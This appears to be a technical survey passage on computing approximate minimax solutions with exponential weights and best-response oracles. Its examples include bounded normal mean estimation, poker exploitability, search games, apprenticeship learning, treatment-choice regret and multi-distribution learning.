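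Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, use random estimates of the payoffs. Their statistician sees one normally distributed observation with variance 1 and must estimate its mean θ, which lies between −m and m. Nature is the finite player and mixes over a grid of I values of θ. In the paper, Nature maximises the squared error, so the signs are reversed relative to this report. The statistician replies with the estimator that has the lowest average squared error under the current mixture, and there is a formula for this estimator. Computing the exact payoffs would take a numerical integral for each grid point, so in each round they instead draw one random observation per grid point and record the squared error.

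For m = 1, their recommended accuracy is ε = 0.1, which takes 141 grid points and about 63,000 rounds. With probability 1 − q, the shortfall from the true value is at most

ε(1 + √(ln(1/q)/ln I)),

or 0.178 at q = 0.05. Half of the original 0.1 is an allowance for the grid, which comes from shortening the finite player's list and has nothing to do with the oracle or the noise. Montiel Olea and Zubova bound it by (3m³ + 4m²)/(I − 1), so only more grid points reduce it. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues make a similar calculation for a policy maker who randomises over 501 threshold rules. Replacing the continuum of thresholds with these 501 adds at most 0.0144 to an error target of 0.15.

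One can also evaluate all n actions on a single random draw each round, as Aradillas Fernández and colleagues suggest for another problem. The estimates still have the right means, and any noise common to all actions cancels in the weights.

One way to bias the update is to let the oracle choose its reply by comparing noisy payoffs and then reuse those payoffs in the update. The chosen reply's payoff is probably overestimated. Among 1,000 candidates with equal true payoffs and independent normal noise, the highest estimate is on average about 3.2 standard deviations too high. Montiel Olea and Zubova avoid this by computing the reply before they draw the observations.

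The other option is to reuse one sample throughout. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (2026) treats games whose payoffs are averages over an unknown distribution, and it computes every reply from the same m data points. The run therefore solves the game defined by the sample. If every sample payoff is within κ of the true one, each term of the duality gap changes by at most κ, so a pair's true gap is at most 2κ larger than its gap in the sample game. The error κ shrinks as m grows, at a rate that depends on how rich the set of payoff functions is. More rounds do not reduce κ, because the sampling error is the same in every round and does not average out.

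### A blind spot

The bounds so far need a limit on the oracle's error, but if a search always overlooks the same part of B, its user does not know how large the error is.

In Game B, where a₁ has loss b², a₂ has loss (1 − b)² and the value is 1/2, suppose the oracle searches only the interval from 0 to 0.5. Against a probability p on a₁, the best action in that interval is either b = 0, with expected payoff 1 − p, or b = 0.5, with payoff 0.25 against both actions. The oracle returns 0 as long as p is below 0.75. Each time it does, a₂ has loss 1 and a₁ has loss 0, so p rises. With T = 100 and η = 0.235, p reaches 0.764 after five rounds. From then on the oracle returns 0.5, both actions have the same loss, and p stays at 0.764.

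| Game B after 100 rounds | Oracle searches [0,1] | Oracle searches [0,0.5]: apparent result | Oracle searches [0,0.5]: true result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability on a₁ | 0.471 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Best payoff against it | 0.529 | 0.25 | 0.757 |
| Payoff the averaged replies secure | 0.5 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 |
| Duality gap | 0.029 | 0.0125 | 0.519 |

The run with the defective oracle puts the value between 0.2375 and 0.25, but the true value is 0.5. It still appears to be the more accurate of the two runs. The action b = 1, which the oracle omits, earns 0.757 against the finite player's mixture. As T grows, the apparent gap goes to zero, while the true gap goes to 0.5.

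If the oracle is exact only on a subset of B, the algorithm solves the game in which the infinite player is restricted to that subset. The finite player's mixture is nearly optimal in that game, but may not be in the full game. Running the algorithm longer, lowering the learning rate, applying the early-stopping test, or calling the oracle repeatedly and keeping the best reply cannot expose the error, because all of these rely on the same oracle.

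A random search can expose the error. Against the averaged mixture, every b above 0.5 earns more than 0.25, so a point drawn at random from [0,1] reveals the error with probability 1/2, and ten points almost certainly do. The error is easy to find here because the game is small and the overlooked actions make up half of B. If they made up a millionth of B, a search of 1,000 random points would find one about once in a thousand searches.

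### What can be checked

In this example, the infinite player's guarantee holds regardless of the oracle's quality. The averaged replies secure 0.2375 in the full game, which can be checked by computing two average payoffs. The same holds in every game, because the guarantee, minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ̄), is the smallest of n recorded averages.

The finite player's guarantee is f(μ̄), the supremum of u(μ̄,b) over all b in B. Each action b gives the lower bound u(μ̄,b) on f(μ̄), so a search can refute a claimed guarantee by finding an action whose payoff exceeds it. Failing to find one does not establish the guarantee unless the search covers B or something else is known about the payoffs.

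Researchers who test poker programs have the same difficulty. They want to know a strategy's exploitability, which is how much it loses to its worst opponent, but in large games nobody can compute that opponent. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, approximated this opponent with a shallow search that used a hand-written rule for valuing positions. The search plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than the worst opponent would, and its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

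Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, compared that search with one guided by a neural network trained against the strategy under test. They used simple strategies in heads-up no-limit poker whose true exploitability they could calculate:

| Strategy under test | True exploitability | Hand-written search | Trained search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
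| Plays at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

The figures are in big blinds per game. Each search found almost all of the exploitability of one strategy but missed about a third of the other's. Without the exact figures, someone using only one search could not have told which case applied. Taking the larger of the two results would have been accurate for both strategies.

Timbers and colleagues also tried to exploit agents they had trained in the style of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. In chess, the trained search beat an agent from early in training but found no exploit against later ones. They attribute this failure to the search never winning a game from which it could learn, and do not take it as proof that the later agents were safe. Those agents could not beat the stronger levels of the chess program Stockfish. In Go, the trained search found a winning exploit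 against an agent that had won every game against two established programs. The agent misjudged how the computer scores certain finished boards.

Proving an upper limit on f(μ̄) requires a fact about the payoffs or a theorem about the oracle. In Game B the payoffs change at a bounded rate, so checking the 101-point grid from the first section proves that f(μ̄) is at most 0.01 above the best payoff found. The greedy procedure for submodular functions is proven to earn at least 0.632 of the best possible payoff, so if its reply earns 0.5, no reply earns more than 0.5/0.632 ≈ 0.79. With a training run or a local search, we have neither kind of guarantee, so the δ in the theorem is an assumption.

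How much oracle errors matter depends on which player the user is. In the reduction of Chen and colleagues, the user is the infinite player. A poor oracle may leave that user with a poor distribution over solutions, but the user can measure how poor it is by evaluating it on all m objectives. The policy maker who randomises over 501 threshold rules is the finite player. For that problem, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues report lower and upper limits on the value of 1.499790 and 1.500158. The lower limit is a minimum over the 501 rules, while the upper limit relies on a numerical search over the possible effects of the policy. They could check that search against an exact solution by Stoye (2012), which gives 1.5 for the same problem without the restriction to threshold rules.

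## Games whose best response can be computed

Some games have an oracle with a provable error bound even though B is infinite. Fixing μ leaves the infinite player with an ordinary optimisation problem:

maximise μ₁u(a₁,b) + … + μₙu(aₙ,b) over b in B.

The difficulty of computing a best response depends on whether a solver that can maximise each of the n payoff functions can also maximise their weighted averages, not on the size of B. A polygon, for example, contains infinitely many points, but a linear function on it reaches its maximum at a corner, which linear programming can find.

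Averages of linear functions are linear and averages of concave functions are concave, so standard solvers handle every mixture of such payoffs. Game A is a concave case. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues cite a linear case from Manski (2023), who wrote the choice of a medical dosage as a linear program. Averaging does not preserve some other helpful properties. A program can maximise a function with a single peak by climbing, but the average of n such functions can have n peaks.

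### Search orders and escape routes

In some games the best response has a formula. Suppose a hider puts an object in one of n boxes, and a searcher opens boxes one at a time until finding it. Opening box i costs cᵢ, and the searcher's total cost is the sum over all boxes opened, including the one that holds the object. The hider has n actions and the searcher has n! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 boxes. The hider is the finite player and wants to maximize the cost, so the signs are reversed here and in the next example.

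If the object is in box i with probability xᵢ, the best reply is to open the boxes in decreasing order of xᵢ/cᵢ. Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, trace this rule to David Blackwell. Suppose the searcher opens boxes i and j one after the other. Opening i first wastes cᵢ if the object is in j, an expected cost of xⱼcᵢ, while opening j first wastes xᵢcⱼ on average. Box i should therefore come first if xᵢ/cᵢ > xⱼ/cⱼ, and any order that breaks the rule has two neighbours whose swap lowers the expected cost. The oracle only has to sort n numbers. The hider's optimal strategy chooses each box with probability proportional to its cost, which makes all the ratios equal. Every order is then a best reply, so the searcher's strategy has to come from averaging, as in Game B.

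In *Evasive path planning under surveillance uncertainty* (Gilles and Vladimirsky, 2018), an evader crosses a region with obstacles to reach a target, while an observer watches from one of r known positions. Position i exposes the evader at a rate Kᵢ(x) at each point x, and the payoff is the total exposure along the path. The evader has uncountably many paths. But if the observer uses position i with probability λᵢ, the expected exposure of a path is its total exposure under the single rate K = λ₁K₁ + … + λᵣKᵣ. The evader's best response is therefore the solution to a shortest-path problem with known weight K(x) at each point x.

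Let U(x) be the lowest exposure with which the evader can reach the target from x, and s(x) its speed there. Then U satisfies the Eikonal equation,

|∇U(x)| s(x) = K(x),

and the cheapest path follows the steepest descent of U. The Fast Marching Method solves this equation on a grid in one pass outwards from the target, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths in a network. The grid covers the two-dimensional region, not the set of paths. Solving r more equations, all linear, gives the path's exposure to each position, which is what the observer's update needs.

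Randomising makes the evader's problem easier to solve. The method Gilles and Vladimirsky use to find the single path with the lowest worst-case exposure requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of positions, whereas the computation for a randomising evader grows at most linearly.

### Planning against an unknown reward

A Markov decision process has states, actions and probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy assigns an action to every state, so 100 states and 5 actions give 5¹⁰⁰ policies, about 10⁷⁰. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, train an apprentice from an expert's behaviour when nobody can write down the reward function. They assume the reward in each state is a weighted average of k known features, with unknown weights.

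In the apprenticeship learning game, the finite player chooses weights on the features and the infinite player chooses the apprentice's policy. The payoff for feature i is the apprentice's expected discounted total of that feature minus the expert's. Once the finite player has chosen a mixture over features, the reward function is known, so the best response is an optimal policy for an ordinary planning problem. Value iteration finds it by repeatedly computing the best action in each state from the current values of the states that may follow. The work depends on the number of states and actions, not on the number of policies.

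The value of this game is never negative. For any fixed weights, some policy is optimal and therefore at least as good as the expert's, so by the minimax theorem some mixture of policies does at least as well as the expert whatever the weights are. If a mixture has a higher total than the expert on every feature, the value is positive and the apprentice outperforms the expert. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng (2004) matches the expert's feature totals, so its apprentice copies the expert's faults too. It also needs on the order of k ln k rounds, compared with ln k for the game.

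The sufficient number of rounds in Syed and Schapire's theorem is

T ≥ 9 ln k/(2(ε′(1 − γ))²),

where γ is the discount factor and ε′ is a third of what remains of the error target ε after subtracting the approximation errors. The planner's error counts once and the error in the estimated feature totals counts twice, just as δ and κ did in the previous section.

Syed and Schapire tested their method in a simulated car on a three-lane road, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, colliding 1.1 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice collided at the same rate, while Syed and Schapire's drove equally fast but collided 0.5 times per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice reproduced its 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second, while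 Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed without collisions or departures. Their method produced the same safe driving when they set the expert's totals to zero, which removes the expert from the problem.

These improvements come from knowing which features are good. If the designer is unsure and includes each feature together with its negative, the game's value is zero and the apprentice can only imitate the expert.

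*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) places the method in a wider family, in which one player adjusts costs and the other adjusts policies, with best response as one option for the policy player. Computing an exact best response requires knowing the transition probabilities. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) does not assume they are known and lets the policy player learn as well, so its bound contains the policy player's regret in place of the oracle error δ.

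### A finite list of decision rules

In statistical decision theory, a decision rule turns data into an action, and its risk R(d,θ) is its expected loss when the true parameter is θ. The statistician chooses a rule to minimize the risk, and an opponent called nature chooses θ to maximize it. If the statistician mixes over a finite list of rules, nature's best response is the parameter value with the highest average risk.

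Aradillas Fernández and colleagues tested the method on a treatment-choice problem whose solution was already known. A policy maker has a study's estimate z of a policy's effect and must decide whether to adopt the policy in a different population. The estimate is normally distributed around the true effect x in the study population, with standard deviation 1. The effect y in the target population may differ from x by up to 3, so even an enormous study would not determine y, which economists call partial identification. The statistician's list contains 501 threshold rules, each of which adopts the policy if z is at least c, with cutoffs c evenly spaced from −3 to 3. The loss is regret, the benefit the policy maker misses by not knowing y. It equals |y| if the policy maker rejects a policy with positive effect or adopts one with negative effect.

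Nature's set B is an unbounded strip of pairs (x,y), but the search needs only one dimension at a time. For a given positive y, the regret is highest when the study is as misleading as possible, at x = y − 3. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function, nature then maximises

y Σᵢ μᵢ Φ(cᵢ + 3 − y)

over y. Negative effects are the mirror image, with x = y + 3. The reply takes two one-dimensional searches and a comparison.

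Running these searches on a grid gives an oracle with a provable error bound. The exact value over all decision rules is 1.5, so nature can always get at least 1.5. No cutoff exceeds 3, so the expression above is at most yΦ(6 − y), which is below 1.5 for every y above 6.8. The best reply therefore has y at most 6.8. Between 0 and 6.8 the slope of the expression is at most 2.8 in absolute value, so a grid with spacing 0.001 finds a reply within 0.0014 of the best, using about 13,600 points for the two signs together.

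The payoffs are at most M ≈ 4.2484, the maximum of yΦ(6 − y). For ε = 0.15, a tenth of the game's value, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues' formula gives 9,974 rounds, which took 239 seconds to run. With the constant from Hoeffding's lemma, 2,494 rounds would give the same guarantee in about a minute. The averaged mixture has a worst-case regret of 1.500158, compared with the exact value of 1.5. Its probability of adopting the policy, as a function of z, nearly matches a known optimal rule, which rises linearly from 0 at z = −2.99 to 1 at z = 2.99.

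Most of this accuracy comes from the starting point. Adopting with a probability that rises in a straight line is equivalent to drawing the cutoff uniformly between −2.99 and 2.99, and the method starts from the uniform mixture of cutoffs between −3 and 3. This starting mixture already has a worst-case regret of about 1.50001, slightly better than the final one. Nature's first two replies are close to the points (0, 3) and (0, −3), and every rule has a regret of 1.5 against an even mixture of these points. The first two rounds therefore contain nearly an exact equilibrium, as they do in Game B. The early-stopping test confirms this, since the gap falls below 0.15 in round two. The example checks that the program is correct but is not a demanding test of speed.

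A variant of the problem shows how much the oracle affects the running time. In this variant, the policy maker believes x is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and nature chooses only y for each x. If the mixture adopts the policy with probability q at a given x, the regret is (1 − q)y for positive y and q|y| for negative y. Nature's best choice is therefore x + 3 or x − 3, whichever gives the larger regret. With this formula, the same 9,974 rounds over the same 501 rules took 0.07 seconds instead of 239. The worst-case regret was 1.458381, compared with an exact value of 1.458333.

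### A finite list of parameter values

The roles can also be swapped. Nature is then the finite player and mixes over n parameter values θ₁, …, θₙ, while the statistician may use any decision rule. Nature maximizes the payoff, so its update multiplies the weights by exp(+η × risk).

A decision rule is a function, so the statistician's set of actions is enormous, but the reply separates into small problems. In the problem of Montiel Olea and Zubova, the statistician estimates a bounded normal mean θ from one observation z. With φ for the standard normal density, the average risk of a rule d under nature's mixture μ is

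∫ Σᵢ μᵢ φ(z − θᵢ)(d(z) − θᵢ)² dz.

The value d(z) appears only in the part of the integral that belongs to z. The statistician can therefore choose the best action for each z on its own, and each choice minimises a quadratic. The solution is the posterior mean,

d(z) = Σᵢ θᵢ μᵢ φ(z − θᵢ) / Σᵢ μᵢ φ(z − θᵢ).

A rule that minimises average risk in this way is called a Bayes rule. Value iteration relies on a similar separation, because it chooses each state's action independently once it has values for the next states.

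The computation can be slow even when the best response is exact. When θ lies between −m and m, Montiel Olea and Zubova's grid grows like m³ and their number of rounds like m⁴ ln m. For m = 3 the formulas give 1,301 grid points and about 2.3 million rounds, and the run took about two hours. For m between 1 and 4, their estimator's worst-case risk is 6% to 18% below that of the best linear estimator, and no estimator can improve on the linear one by more than 20%. The run at m = 1.6, where the improvement was largest, took 45 seconds. When they capped the running time at 15 minutes, the improvement at m = 3 fell from about 14% to almost 6%.

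This separation matters most when there are a huge number of rules. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, study a policy maker who must choose between two treatments after 300 trials of each, where every trial is a success or a failure. Even after using a symmetry of the problem, there are 2⁴⁵³⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁶³⁶) rules without randomisation. Finding a Bayes rule takes only 45,300 comparisons, because it only requires comparing the posterior means of the two treatments for each possible sample. After 2,000 iterations and 51 minutes, they report a rule with a maximal regret of 0.006939. This is slightly below the exact minimum of 0.006940, probably because they search for the worst case only on a grid, which can only understate a maximum.

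Hartline and colleagues combine Bayes rules with planning. In their ski-rental problem, a skier decides each day whether to keep renting or to buy. Each day has good weather with the same unknown probability, and nature mixes over a finite list of these probabilities. The payoff is the skier's expected cost divided by the lowest expected cost for someone who knows the probability. For a fixed mixture, dividing by these costs only changes the weights on the list, so finding the skier's best response is an optimal stopping problem with a prior. The skier needs to remember only how many days have passed and how many were good, so a program can solve the problem by working backwards from the last day.

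### Exponential weights against fictitious play

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also ran the treatment-choice problem with the roles swapped. Nature mixed over 50,601 pairs (x,y), and the statistician replied with the best of the 501 threshold rules. For ε = 0.15 their formula gives 17,378 rounds, but the run took only 14.8 seconds, because scanning the 501 rules for a best response was much faster than the numerical search in the first version.

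They compared both versions with fictitious play, the method Guggenberger and Huang use. Both methods started from uniform weights and ran for the same number of rounds.

| Finite player's list | Method | Upper limit on the value | Lower limit | First round with a gap below 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 threshold rules | Exponential weights | 1.500158 | 1.499790 | 2 |
| 501 threshold rules | Fictitious play | 1.500978 | 1.499031 | 14 |
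| 50,601 parameter points | Exponential weights | 1.500036 | 1.451185 | 4,604 |
| 50,601 parameter points | Fictitious play | 1.500679 | 1.499171 | 24 |

The optimal strategies explain the contrast. On the threshold rules, the optimal mixture is almost uniform, which is where exponential weights starts. On the parameter points, nature's optimal strategy puts probability 1/2 on each of two points. Exponential weights has to move probability off the other 50,599, which is slow at a learning rate chosen for the worst case. Fictitious play adds one point per round and only has to remove what it started with. The lower limit of 1.451 is for nature's averaged mixture. The statistician's averaged replies are close to optimal, although a single Bayes rule against nature's mixture need not be.

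The same pattern appears in a problem from Guggenberger and Huang with 10 trials of one treatment and 20 of another, where nature mixes over about a million pairs of success rates. After 2,764 rounds, exponential weights had a gap of 0.0092. Fictitious play had a gap of 0.000002 and took about a fifth of the time. The target was ε = 0.1, three times the game's value of about 0.0327, so the guarantee gave little information. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.003 would take about 770,000 rounds even with Hoeffding's constant, or roughly seven hours at the speed of this run.

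Fictitious play has no comparable guarantee. Guggenberger and Huang note that it can converge slowly, citing a counterexample by Daskalakis and Pan (2014), but they found it competitive in their applications. The early-stopping test works for either method, so trying fictitious play first adds little work when both players' best responses are easy to compute.

Memory can also limit exponential weights. With three treatments and 1,001 success rates for each, nature's list has about a billion entries, and storing the weights took 16.7 gigabytes. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues reduced this to 0.7 gigabytes by storing the sum of the statistician's past rules instead. The risk is linear in the rule, so this sum determines every weight. With five trials of each treatment there are only 216 possible samples, so the sum is a small table. After 20 rounds, exponential weights had a gap of 0.042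 and had taken 16 minutes, compared with 0.086 and 7 minutes for fictitious play.

### Choosing where to experiment

In the main application of Aradillas Fernández and colleagues' work, the best response is only partly tractable. A trial in Bangladesh trained poor rural households to receive money by mobile phone from relatives working in Dhaka. Among households that used the service, the share saying that the yearly hunger season was not a problem rose by 9.2 percentage points. The problem is to choose where to run the next trial, given that its result will decide whether to offer the training elsewhere.

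Each candidate site is a migration corridor between a home district and a city, described by 13 characteristics such as household income. The policy maker, as the finite player, chooses one of three corridors for the trial, then offers the training in all target corridors if the estimated effect is positive and in none if it is negative. Nature chooses the true effect, which can be any function of the 13 characteristics that changes by at most 1.18 percentage points per unit of distance between corridors.

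Nature's set of functions is infinite-dimensional, but the payoff depends only on the effects at the corridors, of which there are at most 41. Any list of effects that satisfies the distance limit for every pair of corridors extends to a function that satisfies it everywhere. Nature's best-response problem therefore reduces, without loss, to a search over at most 41 numbers with linear constraints. The objective is not concave, and Aradillas Fernández and colleagues maximise it with fmincon, a general-purpose MATLAB optimiser that cannot certify that its answer is a global maximum. They state that their guarantee assumes it is.

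| Target corridors | Dhaka–Pabna | Dhaka–Gaibandha (the original site) | Dhaka–Noakhali | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1,103 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 1,015 | 11 |
| 38 | about 0.6 | about 0.3 | about 0.1 | 1,883 | 293 |

Dhaka–Pabna, the corridor most similar to the others on average, gets nearly all the probability when the only target is its closest neighbour. With more targets, candidates that are more often the closest to a target get higher probabilities. Choosing uniformly at random, the usual way to randomise, is not close to optimal in these cases.

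The structure of the payoff makes it possible to prove a bound on the policy maker's regret. Suppose nature has fixed the effects at the three candidate corridors, which determines the overall probability q of offering the training. A target corridor with effect w then contributes (1 − q)w to the regret if w is positive and q|w| if it is negative, so the worst w is the highest or lowest value that the distance limits allow. With one target corridor, only the three candidate effects remain to be searched, and a fine grid gives a reply with a proven error. With several targets, ignoring the distance limits between them can only raise nature's payoff, so the same search gives a valid, though perhaps loose, upper limit on the regret.

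For a list of three actions, the centre-of-gravity method would also be a better choice than exponential weights. By its formula, it would need about 14 oracle calls to find a mixture as accurate as the one exponential weights found in 1,103, as long as the replies are exact. With so few calls, each one could use a slower search that certifies its answer.

### Where the reply becomes hard

Any maximisation problem is a game in which the finite player has only one action, so games with an arbitrary B are at least as hard as optimisation in general. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues cite Du and Pardalos (1995) as showing that finding a minimax solution is NP-hard in general, and that even deciding whether one exists is sometimes NP-hard. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Exponential weights needs few rounds, so when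 the finite player's list is short, the difficulty of a hard game must lie in the oracle calls.

A best response that is easy to compute against a pure strategy can be difficult to compute against a mixed one. Suppose the hider in the box game hides two objects instead of one. If the searcher knows which two boxes hold them, the best order starts with those two. Hellerstein and colleagues report that the complexity of finding the best order is unknown when the searcher knows only the probability of each pair of boxes.

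High dimension is a more common obstacle. Guggenberger and Huang know of no structure, such as concavity, in nature's side of their problem, so they search a grid of success rates. With four treatments and 1,001 values for each, the grid has about a trillion points.

A smaller B can be harder to search than a larger one. The Bayes formula works because the statistician may choose the action for each sample separately. Guggenberger and Huang note that restricting the statistician to certain rules may make the formula unusable and substantially increase the computing time. For example, a limit on the total number of samples that lead to treatment makes each choice depend on the others. The oracle can try every rule if the restriction leaves 501, but it needs another shortcut if 10¹⁰⁰⁰ remain.

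## Learned and heuristic oracles

A hospital group that trains one diagnostic model for n hospitals may want it to do well at the hospital where it does worst. In this game, the finite player picks a hospital, the infinite player picks a model from a class B, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of one design, and the payoff is the model's accuracy on that hospital's patients. If the finite player plays a mixture μ, a model's average accuracy equals its accuracy on a pooled distribution, in which a patient comes from hospital i's distribution Dᵢ with probability μᵢ. The best response to μ is the most accurate model in B for the pooled data, so finding it is an ordinary training problem.

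Papers on this subject count losses instead of accuracy, so their finite player maximises, as in some of the earlier examples.

### What training on a sample guarantees

A model's accuracy on Dᵢ can only be estimated, since only examples from Dᵢ are available. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model in B with the lowest average loss on a sample. If every model's average loss on the sample is within κ of its true average loss, then the ERM model's true loss is at most 2κ above the lowest true loss in B, so the oracle error δ is at most 2κ.

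For a class of N models and m examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives κ = √(ln(2N/q)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − q. With a million models, 10,000 examples and q = 0.05, κ is 0.030 and δ is at most 0.06. For an infinite class, the VC dimension d plays the role of ln N. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Reaching an oracle error of ε then requires on the order of d/ε² examples.

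This guarantee assumes that we can find the model with the lowest loss on the sample, but it gives no method for doing so. It also covers only one mixture μ, and each update by the finite player produces a new mixture that depends on the examples drawn so far.

Ordinary ERM software can handle weighted examples. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) replaces a weighted problem with one call to an ordinary ERM oracle on a synthetic data set. One way to build such a set is to draw examples at random in proportion to their weights. A subtler problem is that training programs usually minimise a smooth substitute for the number of errors, such as the logistic loss, and the model that minimises the substitute may not be the most accurate.

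### Corruptions and constraints

The finite player can choose corruptions of the inputs instead of data sources. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) let an adversary replace each input with one of a few corrupted versions, and they used an ERM oracle to find a model that does well against the worst choice. With four versions of each of 55,000 images, the adversary has 4^55,000 pure actions. But the payoff is an average over the images, so the adversary can run exponential weights separately for each image, with four weights per image. Its regret is then the average of 55,000 regrets, each at most √(ln 4/(2T)) after T rounds. So 278 rounds of exact ERM are enough for a duality gap of 0.05 on the training sample, however many images there are.

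Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) treated fairness constraints in a similar way. A typical constraint requires a lender's classifier to approve two groups at nearly the same rate. The finite player either adds nothing to the classifier's loss or adds C times the classifier's violation of one constraint. The total is still a sum over examples, so finding the best response to a mixture of penalties means solving a classification problem in which each example has its own loss for each answer.

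The constant C determines how strictly the result obeys the constraints. If some classifier satisfies all of them, averaged play with a gap of ε violates none by more than (1 + ε)/C, because the penalty for a larger violation would exceed the feasible classifier's loss by more than ε. Under this bound, keeping violations to about 0.02 requires C to be about 50. The payoffs then span an interval about 100 wide, so the worst-case number of rounds is about 10,000 times what it would be for payoffs in [0,1].

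### Multi-distribution learning

In multi-distribution learning, the learner can draw examples from any of n unknown distributions and wants a model whose worst loss over all of them is within ε of the lowest achievable in the class. Researchers have studied this version of the game most closely, and they mostly measure how many examples the learner needs, since examples are often harder to obtain than computing time.

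The simplest plan is to draw enough examples from every distribution in advance, which takes on the order of dn/ε². Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, note that any method restricted to data collected beforehand needs this many. They also analyse the obvious way to play the game, which draws a fresh training set in each round. There are about ln n/ε² rounds, and each needs d/ε² examples for the ERM reply, so the total is about d ln n/ε⁴. Ignoring logarithms, this is more than collecting everything in advance takes whenever n is below 1/ε².

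*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reduced the total to about (d + n)/ε², which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Examples for d = 1,000, n = 100, ε = 0.05 | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A single distribution | d/ε² | 400,000 |
| n distributions, data collected in advance | dn/ε² | 40 million |
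| n distributions, fresh training data each round | d/ε⁴ + n/ε² | 160 million |
| n distributions, Zhang and colleagues | (d + n)/ε² | 440,000 |

By this count, a model that must work on a hundred distributions needs only a tenth more data than a model for one.

The algorithm needs fewer examples because it reuses its training data. It keeps one data set and records a probability p for each distribution. The data set contains Sp examples from that distribution, where S is of order (d + n)/ε². When the finite player gives some distribution at least twice its recorded probability, the algorithm raises the records to the highest probabilities given so far and draws the additional examples. In every round, it runs ERM on the whole data set, with the examples reweighted to match the current μ.

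The stored examples are enough because the weighted estimate of a model's loss has low variance. If the data set holds mᵢ examples from Dᵢ, the variance is at most the sum of μᵢ²/mᵢ. When mᵢ is at least Sμᵢ, that sum is at most 1/S, so the estimate is as good as one from S fresh examples of the mixture. S depends on d because the estimate must be accurate for every model in the class, and on n because μ depends on the data, so the estimate must also be accurate for every mixture the finite player might reach.

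The number of stored examples is therefore S times the sum of the n recorded probabilities. That sum could be close to n if each distribution received nearly all the probability at some point. Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum is at most a power of a logarithm when exponential weights is run against a best-responding model class.

Under mild conditions, only about ln n distributions can ever have their probability climb from 1/8 to 1/4. A probability could in principle double in about 1/η rounds, but here the climb takes about 1/η² rounds, because ERM counts a distribution's examples more heavily as its weight grows, which pushes its loss back down. The relative entropy between the mixtures at two moments is at most a constant times η² times the number of rounds between them, and the climb needs a fixed amount of relative entropy. At most eight distributions can have probability 1/8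 or more at once, and the run has about ln n/η² rounds, which gives the ln n bound. A finer version of this count deals with smaller probabilities.

The algorithm draws fresh examples to estimate the n losses for the finite player's update, because ERM chose the model to fit the stored data and the model's loss there is too low. About n fresh examples per round are enough, up to logarithmic factors, because the noise averages out over the rounds. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) adapts this analysis and proves that, with high probability, every reply is nearly the best for its mixture.

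These results describe how the amount of data needed grows, but the printed constants are far too large to use. For ten distributions, d = 100, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the algorithm prescribes 10.6 million rounds and sets S to about six trillion examples. With exact payoffs, also between −1 and 1, 461 rounds would be enough. The analysis also allows an inexact ERM reply if its loss on the stored data is within ε/100 of the lowest.

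A team may be able to return to its data sources only a few times, so the number of sampling rounds matters as well as the number of examples. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives a method that needs only about √n rounds for n distributions, instead of about ln n/ε², with the same total of (d + n)/ε² examples. If some model in the class makes no errors on any distribution, three rounds reduce the total from dn/ε to about d√n/ε, a factor of ten for a hundred distributions. The totals near (d + n)/ε² all apply to a random choice among many trained models. Zhang and colleagues show that requiring a single model from the class can raise the total back to dn/ε².

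### Which oracle to assume

Assos and colleagues argue that theorists should first choose oracles that are available in practice, then ask what guarantees are possible with them. They criticize the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988 for predicting labels one at a time. For each new input, the algorithm divides the models that fit all earlier labels into those that predict 0 and those that predict 1. It computes the Littlestone dimension of both sets and predicts the label of the set with the larger dimension. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any learner even when some model in the class is always right, and in that case the algorithm never makes more mistakes than this number.

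Even one step of the algorithm is hard to carry out. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) reports that approximating the Littlestone dimension within any constant factor is intractable. It also cites Hasrati and Ben-David, who found classes of finite Littlestone dimension for which no computer program can carry out the algorithm. Machine-learning software, by contrast, routinely attempts ERM.

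Giving up the stronger oracle greatly increases the number of mistakes in the worst case. Attias and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to finitely many ERM calls must make on the order of 2^d mistakes, where d is the Littlestone dimension, even if it can submit any labelled data. For d = 20, that is about a million mistakes instead of 20. Assos and colleagues accept this worst case because each step of their algorithms is fast and the runs often end long before the bound.

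The exponential bound does not apply to the game with one finite player. It applies to a learner that must predict before it sees the label, whereas the infinite player replies to a known μ. When both players have infinitely many actions, a poor choice of oracle again leads to worse bounds.

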